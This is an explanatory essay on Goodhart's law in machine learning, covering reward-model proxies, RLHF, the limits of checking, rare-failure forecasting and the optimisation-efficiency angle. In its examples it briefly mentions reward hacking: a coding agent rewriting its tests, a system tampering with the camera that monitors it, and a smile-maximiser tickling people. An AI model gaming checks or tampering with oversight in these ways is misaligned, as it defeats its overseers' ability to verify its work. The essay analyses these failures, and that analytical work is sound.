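# Proxy design errors and Goodhart's law: lost optimisation efficiency and divergence in unchecked extreme cases

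## What a proxy is and where its design can go wrong

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity is liable to collapse when the authorities use it for control. Many fields have since borrowed the idea, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suspect that this has made the term ambiguous. In machine learning, it usually refers to the problem that arises when a designer wants something too complex or too costly to measure, chooses a measure to stand in for it, and then optimises hard for that measure.

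Suppose a university wants to admit the applicants who understand mathematics best. Understanding is the true goal, G, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The university can't measure understanding directly, so it ranks applicants by an exam score, which is the proxy, M. If an applicant's understanding deserves 70 marks but they score 78, the discrepancy, ξ = M − G, is 8 marks, which might come from lucky questions or good exam technique. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the process selects or changes options to raise the proxy. Admitting only the top one in a thousand applicants applies much more pressure than admitting the top half. The letters G and M are Manheim and Garrabrant's. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also uses them, with ξ for the discrepancy, to argue that the quantity on which developers train an AI model is at best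 a proxy for what they want from it.

A discrepancy does harm only when it differs between applicants by enough to change their ranking. If the examiners add ten marks to every paper, every ξ rises by ten and the same people get in. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI models exploit faulty training signals, likewise calls a proxy misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true goal ranks the options.

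### Reward models

In work on language models the standard example of a proxy is the reward model, a model that developers train on human or AI judgements so that it can score another model's outputs. Paying people to grade every output during training would cost too much. Developers therefore collect a limited amount of human feedback and, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, train a model to stand in for the people. The graders see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, on criteria such as clarity, relevance and accuracy in the account that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives. The reward model turns each answer into a single number r, and training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two of them predicts which answer people will choose. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

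P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so the absolute level of a reward model's score has no meaning on its own. Calculating ξ therefore requires first putting M and G on a common scale.

Next, developers optimise the language model against the scores. The model writes answers, the reward model grades them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy, which is the model's behaviour before this stage. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the objective as

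average reward − λ × KL(new policy ‖ reference policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Economists will recognise an adjustment cost. A small λ makes movement cheap and so means strong optimisation pressure; a large λ keeps the model close to where it started.

This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective" and gives this as the reason the optimisation needs restraining. He also points out that RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Developers also use AI judges in place of human graders, and automatic checkers such as unit tests for code. These are proxies too. An AI judge passes on its own blind spots, Wang and colleagues note,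 while a checker that tests only the final answer gives full credit to a lucky guess supported by invented reasoning.

### Fronsdal's claim

Nobody can compare a proxy, such as an exam or a reward model, with its goal in every situation. In *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (June 2024), Kai Fronsdal argues that the designer should therefore expect to lose some optimisation efficiency, because the proxy only approximates the goal, and should expect the two to diverge, particularly in extreme cases "that we either overlooked or lacked the resources to examine". Optimisation efficiency here means how closely the direction of change that raises the proxy, M, fastest lines up with the direction that raises the goal, G, fastest.

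The claim comes from a blog post that Fronsdal wrote for a Stanford course, Aligning Superintelligence. The post supports it with only examples, a short theorem and one toy neural network, so it is best read as a hypothesis. His two main examples come from RLHF. Human feedback is noisy, so a model that learns from it will end up somewhat worse than one that learns from a perfect judge, if such a judge could exist. Unusually long inputs are expensive to produce and evaluate, so training rarely covers them, and the proxy may diverge from the goal there.

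A proxy can differ from the goal without any loss of efficiency, as when an exam gives everybody ten extra marks. Fronsdal's claim that any difference makes some loss unavoidable is therefore too strong. It does hold in the simplest model that Manheim and Garrabrant use, where the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise, because the noise differs from option to option.

The other gap is in the step from unexamined cases to divergent ones. Leaving a case unchecked gives no evidence that the proxy fails there. Optimisation closes this gap because an optimiser moves towards cases that score high, including those the proxy greatly overrates. So how strongly we should expect divergence depends on how much went unchecked, how hard someone optimises, and whether the optimiser can reach cases the proxy overrates.

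### Other ways for a proxy to fail

Bad proxy design is only one cause of Goodhart failures. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms, based on a list Garrabrant published in December 2017. Fronsdal keeps most of the list but arranges it differently.

| Form | What goes wrong | In the admissions case | Where Fronsdal puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high M also selects for a high ξ | The top scorers are good and were also lucky on the day | Proxy design |
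| Extremal | Selection reaches situations where M's usual relation to G no longer holds | At full marks the exam cannot separate the good from the brilliant | Proxy design |
| Causal | An action on the system changes how M relates to G | Teachers drill exam technique, and marks rise faster than understanding | Causal design |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the choice of M | Applicants buy a leaked paper | A way of using any of the other failures |

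Within causal design, Fronsdal distinguishes tampering, where the agent being optimised changes the causal structure linking M to G, from generalization, where outside events change it. A system that controls the camera its owners use to check on a diamond can tamper. An outside change occurs when a maze-solving program that always found its cheese in the same corner during training is given a maze with the cheese elsewhere. Fronsdal drops the adversarial form from the list of mechanisms because an adversary can use any of them, and Manheim and Garrabrant say much the same about how adversarial failures arise.

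Regressional and extremal errors can be grouped together because, as Manheim and Garrabrant observe, both can occur when the designer only selects among options and does not intervene in the system. The fault then lies in M itself, and a sufficiently thorough comparison of M with G would reveal it before anyone acted. Optimising a language model against a fixed reward model mostly falls into this category, because training changes which answers appear but not the score or quality of a given answer to a given prompt. A coding agent that rewrites the tests meant to check its work falls outside it, because the agent has changed what a pass means. Current papers still use the four forms. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites them and concludes from the wider literature that the gap between proxy and goal is a property of the proxy and does not depend on the optimiser's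 intent.

It is debatable whether regressional error should count as a case of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's sentence describes a regularity that collapses, but in the noise model M equals G plus noise at the top of the range just as it does in the middle. The only mistake is to expect the top scorers to be as good as their scores, which makes regressional error milder. In simple cases of this kind, the option with the highest M is still the best bet, even though its G is probably lower than its M.

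Extremal error can be much worse, and it has two subtypes.

Manheim and Garrabrant call one of them model insufficiency. The designer has learned or assumed a relation that is roughly right within the range of the observations, and optimisation moves outside that range. Suppose that t hours of exam drill a month add t − 0.01t² units of understanding, and that a school which has only observed pupils doing up to five hours treats the benefit as simply t. At five hours the simplification is off by 0.25 units out of 5, which nobody would notice. At fifty hours understanding peaks at 25 units while the school's measure shows 50, and at a hundred hours the pupils have gained nothing. Drill beyond fifty hours is over-optimisation, because the proxy keeps rising after the true goal has begun to fall.

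The other subtype is a change of regime. The designer may have learned the relation correctly for the whole observed region, but a different relation holds beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design tolerance. Readings from ordinary days may predict wind damage very well, but a reading near the top of the scale can come from a much stronger wind than the gauge indicates, and the prediction fails. In their formula, G = M + x up to some threshold a and G = M + y above it, so the discrepancy jumps from −x to −y at the threshold.

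With model insufficiency, the observations in principle contain the information needed to repair the proxy. More data or a more flexible formula can recover the missing term, though this is hard when the observations cover a narrow range. If the proxy fails because of a change of regime, no amount of data from below the threshold will show what happens above it.

### Four ways to build a proxy

How a proxy goes wrong depends partly on how its designer made it, and one design error is to leave features out. Wang and colleagues describe a reward as a compression of many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into a single score. Different behaviours can then receive the same score, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, optimisation will favour it. Theorists have proved results about what happens to the omitted qualities.

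A designer can also keep the right variables but simplify the formula that combines them, as the school did when it dropped the squared term. People often do this knowingly, because a simple measure is easier to explain and apply. They tend to drop terms that look negligible in the data at hand, but those terms may be large elsewhere.

A designer can also measure something that only correlates with the goal. Fronsdal imagines a system that is supposed to make people happy but counts smiles, so it ends up tickling people against their will. A proxy like this is open to causal failure as well as faulty design, because smiles have causes other than happiness and a capable system can use those to produce smiles without making people happier.

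Finally, the designer can learn the proxy from data, as in reward modelling. The weak point is coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible situations the data sample. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were scarce in the reward model's training data, and superficial signs of quality then dominate the score. Developers can extend coverage to outputs the updated model has already produced by collecting new human feedback on them and refining the reward model, a loop that *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes.

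In practice the four ways overlap. A reward model, for example, is a learned proxy, but it also omits qualities that graders had no time to check and may rely on correlates such as length or an authoritative tone.

### An example with three outputs

Gans gives a small example in which all the quantities are known. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C. True quality is the probability that an answer is acceptable. The proxy is a faulty reward equal to 0.6 times true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which graders happened to favour but which has no bearing on whether an answer is acceptable. The spurious feature is 0.2 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.0 for C.

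| Output | Starting probability | True quality G | Proxy score M | Discrepancy ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

Before any optimisation, the average quality is 0.743 and the proxy looks trustworthy. The correlation between M and G across the model's outputs, weighted by frequency, is about 0.88. Nearly all of that agreement comes from A and B, which make up 98% of outputs and which the proxy ranks correctly. C, the other 2%, has the lowest quality of the three and the highest score. Its score is only 0.02 above A's, so it is an extreme case far more because it is rare than because it scores highly.

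## Mathematical results: why a proxy cannot be checked everywhere

A designer who compared quality with score for all three answers in Gans's example would catch the problem at once. Real designers can't make this comparison for every case, for several reasons that require different remedies.

One reason a proxy cannot be checked everywhere is that there are too many situations. Suppose prompts to a language model differ in only twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the prompt is long, contains code or comes from a child. That gives 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, and ten more features raise the count to about 1.07 billion. A grader who spent one minute on each combination and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about nine years for the smaller set and nearly 9,000 years for the larger.

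Well-chosen tests help a great deal if failures depend on only a couple of features at a time. Eight prompts can cover every combination of settings for every pair of the twenty features. But a failure that needs six particular settings together occurs in only one combination in 64, so eight prompts will probably miss it. Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, raises the same difficulty about working out causes. He argues that even randomised trials don't reveal causal structure well unless they test "the full factorial set of cases".

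Checking a proxy is also hard because each comparison requires a judgement of G, which can be expensive even when there are few situations. To find out how well its applicants understand mathematics, the university might have to teach them for three years. A bigger budget helps with this obstacle, though none would be large enough to cover a billion combinations.

Sometimes G has no settled value. The university may know what understanding mathematics means for pupils who work with pen and paper, but may never have decided whether an applicant who can solve hard problems only with software understands it. More grading won't settle this, because the graders would be deciding what the goal is rather than measuring it. Most of the mathematical work assumes that G is defined and concerns what a limited number of judgements can establish.

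### What a clean run of checks shows

Suppose the designer draws n outputs at random and examines each one carefully. If a fraction p of all outputs are bad, a single check misses the problem with probability 1 − p, and all n checks miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n.

To find the failure rate at which a clean run becomes implausible, set this equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

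p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a designer who finds no failures in n checks has a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If the rate were higher than 3/n, n checks without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what the designer had reason to believe beforehand.

In the three-output example, the starting model produces C 2% of the time. Fifty random checks miss C with probability 0.98^50 = 0.36, and a hundred checks miss it with probability 0.13. The designer needs 149 checks for a 95% chance of seeing C at least once. If C appeared once in a million outputs, the designer would need about 3 million checks for the same chance.

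The formula does not include the number of possible situations. A million clean checks put the same bound on the failure rate, 3 in a million, whether the system has a billion possible inputs or 10^100. Similarly, a pollster doesn't need a larger random sample for a country of 300 million people than for one of 3 million. This weakens the popular argument that scale makes aligning AI impossible. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, makes that argument and compares the problem with the enormous number of possibilities in chess. Scale does rule out certainty. A system that answers a billion prompts a day could satisfy the bound and still fail 3,000 times a day.

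The rule also depends on graders recognising failures. If they notice only half of the bad outputs, C shows up as a failure in 1% of checks instead of 2%, and the designer needs 299 checks instead of 149. If they notice none, no number of checks will help.

A more serious problem for proxies is that the rule covers only the distribution the designer drew the checks from, and optimisation changes that distribution. Suppose the designer makes 100 checks and happens not to see C. The rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of C, which is correct for the original distribution, where the true rate is 2%. If the developer then optimises for the proxy alone, with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model eventually produces C every time, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

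Limiting the optimisation preserves part of the guarantee. Suppose the developer draws 16 answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The chosen answer can be bad only if at least one of the 16 was bad, so selection can raise the failure rate by a factor of at most 16. If 3,000 checks of the starting model find no bad answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% before selection and 1.6% after it. This is consistent with Manheim's warning against moving too quickly towards a better score without external checks, especially outside the range of the sample.

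Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. American drivers at the time caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

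That case requires the fewest miles because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the rate for human drivers would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less serious outcomes are much easier to study because they are more common. For injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough, and the fleet could drive that far in about two months. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale, and that developers would need other methods as well. Software updates add to the difficulty, because miles driven by the old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

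### Why a good average score guarantees little

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring its average error on a set of examples. This is a sensible test for ordinary prediction, where the model will later be used on similar examples. But a reward model also influences what the language model writes, so its errors affect which examples it scores later.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which low average error in a learned reward is enough to ensure low regret. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and its regret is the true value lost by following it instead of the best policy. Let D be the distribution of situations and actions in the test data. Suppose a bad policy has a regret of at least L, and the situations and actions it involves make up less than a fraction ε of D. The paper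 shows that some learned reward then has an average error below ε, measured as a fraction of the true reward's range, yet makes the bad policy optimal.

The proof constructs a learned reward that matches the true reward everywhere except on the situations and actions that the bad policy involves, where it assigns the highest reward available. The bad policy then collects the maximum at every step, so no other policy can beat it. The learned reward is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the data, and the error at each point is no larger than the full range of the true reward, so the average error is below ε.

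For a simple case, take one prompt with two possible answers and two policies, each of which always gives the same answer.

| | Always gives the good answer | Always gives the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its answer in the test data | 99% | 1% |
| True reward G | 1 | 0 |
| Learned reward M | 1 | 1.1 |

The average error is 0.01 × 1.1 = 0.011, so the learned reward looks almost perfect, but optimising it selects the bad answer and loses all the available value. If the bad answer made up only 0.1% of the data, the average error would be ten times smaller, but optimisation would give the same result. A test set with fewer bad answers therefore makes this proxy look more accurate without making it safer to optimise.

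In the same example, a low enough average error would guarantee the good choice. The bad answer can overtake the good one only if the errors on the two answers add up to at least 1. The average error is smallest when all of that error is on the bad answer, which adds 0.01 × 1 to the average. An average error below 0.01 would therefore rule out the bad choice. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data give every situation and action some positive probability. But the error their guarantee allows shrinks in proportion to the probability of the least likely case in the data.

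For language models, this makes the guarantee useless in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers. At least one must have a probability of 10^−470 or less, and no developer could measure an average error that small.

Deliberately over-representing bad behaviour in the data works when there are few kinds of bad behaviour. Fluri and colleagues show that it fails when there are more than 1/ε bad policies with no combination of situation and action in common, where ε is the proxy's average error on the data. With 1,000 such policies, any dataset gives at least one of them no more than 0.1% of the coverage, so a proxy with an average error of 1% could still reward that policy highly. They also show that similar problems persist under the KL penalty used in RLHF.

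These results show that such failures can happen, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce a reward model with an error in such a damaging place. A real reward model may generalise well to answers that were rare in its training data. In practice, the theorem means that the designer can't tell from the average error on old data whether the reward model has such an error. Collecting new judgements on the optimised model's answers would reveal the failure in the table at once.

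### Two attempts to prove that checking must fail

Other checking methods might do better than random sampling. A lower bound would limit how much better any method of a given kind could do. Two recent papers claim lower bounds with dramatic consequences for rare cases, but their theorems don't fully support these claims.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation. There are N agents, some human and some AI, who hold different beliefs about which of S possible states the world is in. They exchange messages until their estimates of K objectives agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that, for some objectives and starting beliefs, any way of conducting the conversation needs a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

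K × N² × log(1/ε).

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The bound becomes exponential only if the number of objectives or agents is exponentially large, which might happen if someone tried to list every human value separately.

The agents in this theorem are honest, perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi argues that real agents could only do worse, which is a fair defence of these assumptions, but it doesn't cover the objectives and starting beliefs, which the theorem allows to be as difficult as possible. Real objectives often overlap. For example, somebody who has settled what counts as an honest answer about medicine has already learned a lot about honest answers in law. Nayebi accepts that exploiting this kind of structure could make alignment tractable.

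The claim about rare cases comes from a separate result on agents with limited computing power, who learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. For any protocol of the type Nayebi considers, there are two agents whose beliefs differ by a small distance ν but who need at least about 1/ν samples before they can begin to communicate. Nayebi then sets ν to about e^−S, where S is the number of states, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with S. With 20 states, it is around 500 million.

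The exponential number of samples comes entirely from the choice of ν. With ν = 0.1, the same theorem requires only about ten samples, however many states there are. As with the one-in-a-million output, very rare things take very many draws to find. Before the agents learn anything about which state they are in, a disagreement as small as e^−20 changes the expected value of an objective scored from 0 to 1 by roughly a billionth at most. It matters only if a rare state is so harmful that the average is the wrong measure.

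Nayebi concludes from this result that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designer wants, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. The theorem does not establish this, because it models agents who are trying to agree and includes no proxy that anyone optimises. As with Fronsdal's claim, unsampled states cause problems only if the proxy overrates some of them and the optimiser can reach those. Nayebi also calculates that two agents with a single task could need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. This does not support the conclusion either, because it is an upper bound for one protocol, and a better protocol might be quick.

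These objections do not undermine Nayebi's practical advice that designers should concentrate their checking on the situations where failure would do the most harm, rather than spread it evenly.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, stays closer to RLHF. Suppose that a fraction α of prompts are hard, in the sense that human feedback on them is biased, and that there are two candidate reward functions which disagree only on the hard prompts. Choosing the wrong one costs γ in true value. On a hard prompt the graders' choices differ from a coin flip by ε, so that one answer wins with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε. On all other prompts their choices are pure coin flips. Gaikwad proves that after n queries any learner must, in at least one of the two cases, expect to lose at least

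(γ/4) × e^(−nακ), where κ is about 8ε² when ε is small.

In the abstract, Gaikwad describes this as a need for "exponentially many samples" and calls rare edge cases with subtly biased feedback an exponentially hard learning problem. The formula doesn't support that reading. The exponent is negative, so the unavoidable loss shrinks exponentially as the learner collects more labels. Solving for the number of queries at which the bound falls to a target loss η gives

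n = ln(γ/4η) / (ακ),

which grows like 1/(αε²). Making hard prompts half as common doubles the number of queries, and halving the bias quadruples it. If 1% of prompts are hard and ε is 0.1, about 4,000 queries bring the bound down from γ/4 to γ/100. That could be expensive if each label takes an expert a day, but it isn't exponential.

Gaikwad also considers a designer with a "calibration oracle", which flags the hard prompts. With the same numbers, the designer would look through about 23,000 prompts to find 230 flagged ones, and people would label only those 230, which helps when labelling is the expensive part. The number of prompts still grows like 1/(αε²), so the oracle does not remove an exponential barrier.

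The paper's definition of the labels has a deeper problem. Suppose a hard prompt has two answers, A and B, and ε is 0.1. In the first case, A is better, and graders prefer the better answer with probability 0.6. In the second case, B is better, and graders prefer the better answer with probability 0.4. Graders pick A 60% of the time in both cases, so no number of labels can show which answer is better, even if an oracle flags every hard prompt. The lower bound remains true but is much too weak, and the result about the oracle fails.

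One could repair the oracle result by assuming that graders prefer the better answer 60% of the time in both cases, but the theorem would then be about noisy feedback rather than systematically wrong feedback. If the feedback might be reversed on some prompts, the designer needs a more trustworthy source of judgement for those prompts, because more labels from the same graders would only make the designer more confident in the wrong answer.

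Other assumptions are also hard to accept. One is that graders choose at random on ordinary prompts. Their feedback would then teach a reward model nothing about most of its work, whereas in practice feedback is most informative on easy cases. Gaikwad also assumes that the bias is equally strong on every hard prompt and that prompts arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and acknowledges these restrictions. The latest version of the paper describes a simulation that would test the theory but reports no results.

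A more useful result in the paper doesn't depend on the labels. Suppose optimisation multiplies the probability of each case by a factor that rises exponentially with its proxy score. Gaikwad shows that the share of hard cases then grows whenever the proxy gives them above-average scores. He applies this to prompts, which developers usually fix in advance, but the same formula holds for answers. In the three-output example, the average proxy score starts at 0.55 and C scores 0.64, so C becomes more common as soon as the developer applies any optimisation pressure.

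### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only whether each check passed or failed, but a check can provide more information. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a developer can sometimes calculate that a harmful answer had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, even though the model gave a harmless one. Researchers have used these probabilities to estimate the frequency of failures too rare to observe.

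Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on small language models, in a setting where they could establish the right answer. They asked how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by brute force with about 4 billion random inputs. Each estimation method was then allowed only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these events to occur even once under ordinary sampling.

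One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare token and corrects for the search by giving less weight to inputs it draws more often than chance would. An input drawn 1,000 times more often counts for a thousandth as much. In the other family, activation extrapolation, the method runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the internal scores from which the model picks a token. It then fits a probability distribution to those scores and calculates how often the rare token would score highest. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. So someone who can look inside the model or direct the search does not necessarily need as many checks as the rule of three requires for random sampling.

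In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extended this to larger models and to behaviour that developers worry about, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. They estimated the probability that each query in a test set would elicit the behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are much higher than the rest. A deployed model receives far more queries than a test set contains, so the risk depends on how likely the worst of those queries is to elicit the behaviour.

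To forecast this, they convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the most dangerous queries in the test and extend it.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above about one in 3,000. A test of one answer to each of 1,000 queries would very probably produce no failures. Between those two points the score rises from −2.63 to −2.08, a gain of 0.55 for each tenfold drop in frequency. If the line continues, one query in 10,000 has a p above 1%, and one in a million has a p above 21%. A company that expects many millions of queries should then expect the behaviour to occur, even if the test produced no failures.

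Jones and colleagues compared such forecasts with results on much larger sets of queries. They found that they could predict the emergence of several kinds of undesirable behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number of queries in the test, which would be 10 million for a developer with 10,000 test queries. This is a substantial gain over the rule of three, but a service that handles billions of queries would still be outside the range they tested.

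The method assumes that the fitted line continues beyond the test data, so the forecast fails if the pattern changes there. If a rare phrase switches a model into quite different behaviour, and no test query comes close to that phrase, the forecast will miss that behaviour. The forecast also applies only to the kind of queries that the developer sampled. Users who search for a way to cause the failure will find dangerous queries sooner than it predicts.

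Both approaches also need a scorer that can detect the failure. This was easy for Wu and Hilton because they were looking for a specific token. Detecting dangerous chemical advice takes an expert or a trained classifier. Detecting a fabricated proof may take as much work as judging G directly, and a classifier that takes less work is itself a proxy that misses some failures. If it accepts a certain kind of fabricated proof, the estimated probability of that failure will be close to zero on every query, so extrapolating to a billion queries will not reveal it.

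## Mathematical results: how an approximate proxy wastes optimisation

A proxy with no rare failures can still be slightly wrong everywhere. Part of the effort to raise the proxy then widens the gap between the proxy and the goal instead of advancing the goal. We can calculate how much effort is wasted in two standard situations: when an optimiser adjusts one system in small steps, and when a selector picks the best option from a list.

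### Measuring the loss as an angle

*A Model of Goodhart's Law* deals with gradual adjustment. A system has some adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient of the proxy M is an arrow that points in the direction in which M rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. Write m for the gradient of M and g for the gradient of the goal G. Optimisation efficiency is the cosine of the angle between them,

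efficiency = (m · g) / (‖m‖ × ‖g‖),

where m · g is the dot product and ‖m‖ is the length of m.

An efficiency of 1 means that the arrows point the same way and no effort is wasted. Between 0 and 1, the goal still rises, but by less than it could. At 0.97, for example, a tiny step gains 97% of what an equally long step in the best direction would. Below 0, raising the proxy lowers the goal. Fronsdal identifies regressional error with an efficiency below 1, and extremal error with a stretch of the optimisation during which efficiency stays below 0. Reinforcement learning researchers use a related angle, between whole reward functions.

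The cosine describes only very small steps, and a real training step has some length. Suppose the optimiser moves θ by αm, where α is the learning rate, and let C be the fastest that G's gradient can change per unit of distance. After the system has moved by s × m, the gradient of G differs from g by at most Cs‖m‖, so G is rising at a rate of at least m · g − Cs‖m‖². Adding this up from s = 0 to s = α gives

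gain in G ≥ α(m · g) − ½Cα²‖m‖².

The first term is the gain that the angle promises. The second is the most that curvature can take back. The gain is certainly positive if

efficiency > ½ × αC‖m‖ / ‖g‖.

Fronsdal states this condition without the ½. His version is sufficient but twice as strict as necessary, because it guarantees that G is still rising when the step ends, while a net gain only requires G to finish higher than it started. Both versions imply that a short enough step up the proxy increases G whenever efficiency is above zero. Both also require shorter steps where the proxy is steep and the goal is nearly flat, since a long step there can carry the system past the goal's peak.

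### An example with two dials

Suppose a designer is setting two dials, x and y. The goal is −½ times the squared distance from (1, 0), and the proxy is −½ times the squared distance from (1, 1), so the proxy has the correct target for x but not for y. The dials start at (−3, 0), where the proxy's gradient is m = (4, 1) and the goal's gradient is g = (4, 0), giving an efficiency of 4/√17 ≈ 0.970. Small steps along the proxy's gradient move the dials in a straight line to (1, 1).

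| Share of path covered | Efficiency | Proxy M | Goal G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.970 | −8.500 | −8.000 |
| 1/2 | 0.882 | −2.125 | −2.125 |
| 4/5 | 0.514 | −0.340 | −0.640 |
| 16/17 | 0 | −0.029 | −0.471 |
| Approaching 1 | −0.243 | 0 | −0.500 |

Efficiency reaches zero after 16/17 of the path. Over the rest of the path, the proxy gains another 0.029 and the goal loses the same amount. This over-optimisation does very little harm here, because a designer who continues to the end still gets 7.5 of the 8 units available.

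The example also shows how the two step conditions differ. G's gradient changes at the same rate everywhere (C = 1), so both conditions are exact. The largest first step Fronsdal's condition allows is α = 16/17, which reaches G's maximum along the line. The standard condition allows steps up to α = 32/17, where G has risen and then fallen back to −8.

The discrepancy is ξ = y − ½ along the whole path, including the point where efficiency turns negative. At the start, moving x towards 1 increases the goal a lot, and raising y reduces it very little. The benefit shrinks as x approaches 1 and the harm grows as y moves away from 0, until the harm is larger than the benefit. Fronsdal's formal definition of extremal error therefore covers more than breakdowns in extreme or unexamined cases. An ordinary, fully known discrepancy can satisfy it because moving x closer to 1 adds little to the goal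 while the optimiser is still raising y.

Efficiency also depends on the starting point. From (1, 5), both arrows point straight down the whole way, so efficiency stays at 1 even though the proxy and the goal differ. The optimiser still stops half a unit short of the best value of G. Perfect efficiency therefore does not guarantee a good result, because it measures the direction of travel and not where the optimiser stops.

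Efficiency also depends on the units. If the designer recorded y on a scale with ten times as many divisions, the starting efficiency would be 0.9997 for the same goal and proxy. Comparing the efficiencies of two proxies makes sense only if the description of the system stays the same.

### Fronsdal's ten-point network

Fronsdal measured the angle in a small experiment. He trained a neural network with 50 neurons in its hidden layer on ten data points from a linear relationship with added noise. The proxy was how well the network fitted those ten points, and the goal was how well it fitted separate test points.

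The fit to the training points improved throughout training. The fit to the test points improved for the first 10 epochs (passes through the data) and then got worse. The angle between the training and test gradients started below 90 degrees, went above 90 after 10 epochs, and oscillated just above 90 after 20. The length of the training gradient shrank towards zero, while that of the test gradient stayed at around 5.

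The angle passed 90 degrees at about the time test performance began to worsen, but this is weak evidence for the model. For small steps, the goal falls exactly when the angle is above 90 degrees, so the two had to coincide. The experiment does show that someone who can measure the goal can track efficiency during training. It does not show how often efficiency turns negative in larger systems, and its flexible network and ten noisy data points made overfitting very likely.

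Fronsdal also offers an explanation for why the angle settled near 90 degrees. Close to the proxy's peak its gradient is tiny, and small changes can swing it round, so he treats its direction as random. For two random directions in d dimensions, the probability density of the cosine z is proportional to

(1 − z²)^((d−3)/2).

The cosine has an average of zero and a variance of 1/d. The squares of the d coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d, which is the variance. (Fronsdal's derivation ends with 1/(d − 1), a small error when d is large.) A typical cosine is therefore about 0.1 in size with 100 dimensions and about 0.001 with a million. If the argument holds, the last stage of optimising a large network on a proxy barely helps or harms the goal.

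The weak assumption is that the direction is random and unrelated to G. In the two-dial example, the proxy's gradient points the same way throughout. More generally, an optimiser on a smooth hill climbs the steep directions first and approaches the peak along the shallowest one. If the goal also depends on that direction, efficiency can stay far from zero in any number of dimensions. The assumption is more reasonable when developers estimate each gradient from a small random batch of data, because near the peak the sampling noise can be larger than the gradient.

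### Selecting the best of many options

A university can't nudge its applicants along a gradient. It has a list of people and picks the ones with the highest scores. Suppose that understanding, G, follows a normal distribution with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and that the exam adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 7.5. Scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5, and the correlation ρ between score and understanding is 10/12.5 = 0.8. The expected understanding of an applicant who scores M is

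50 + ρ²(M − 50),

so each mark above the average is evidence of only 0.64 of a mark of extra understanding.

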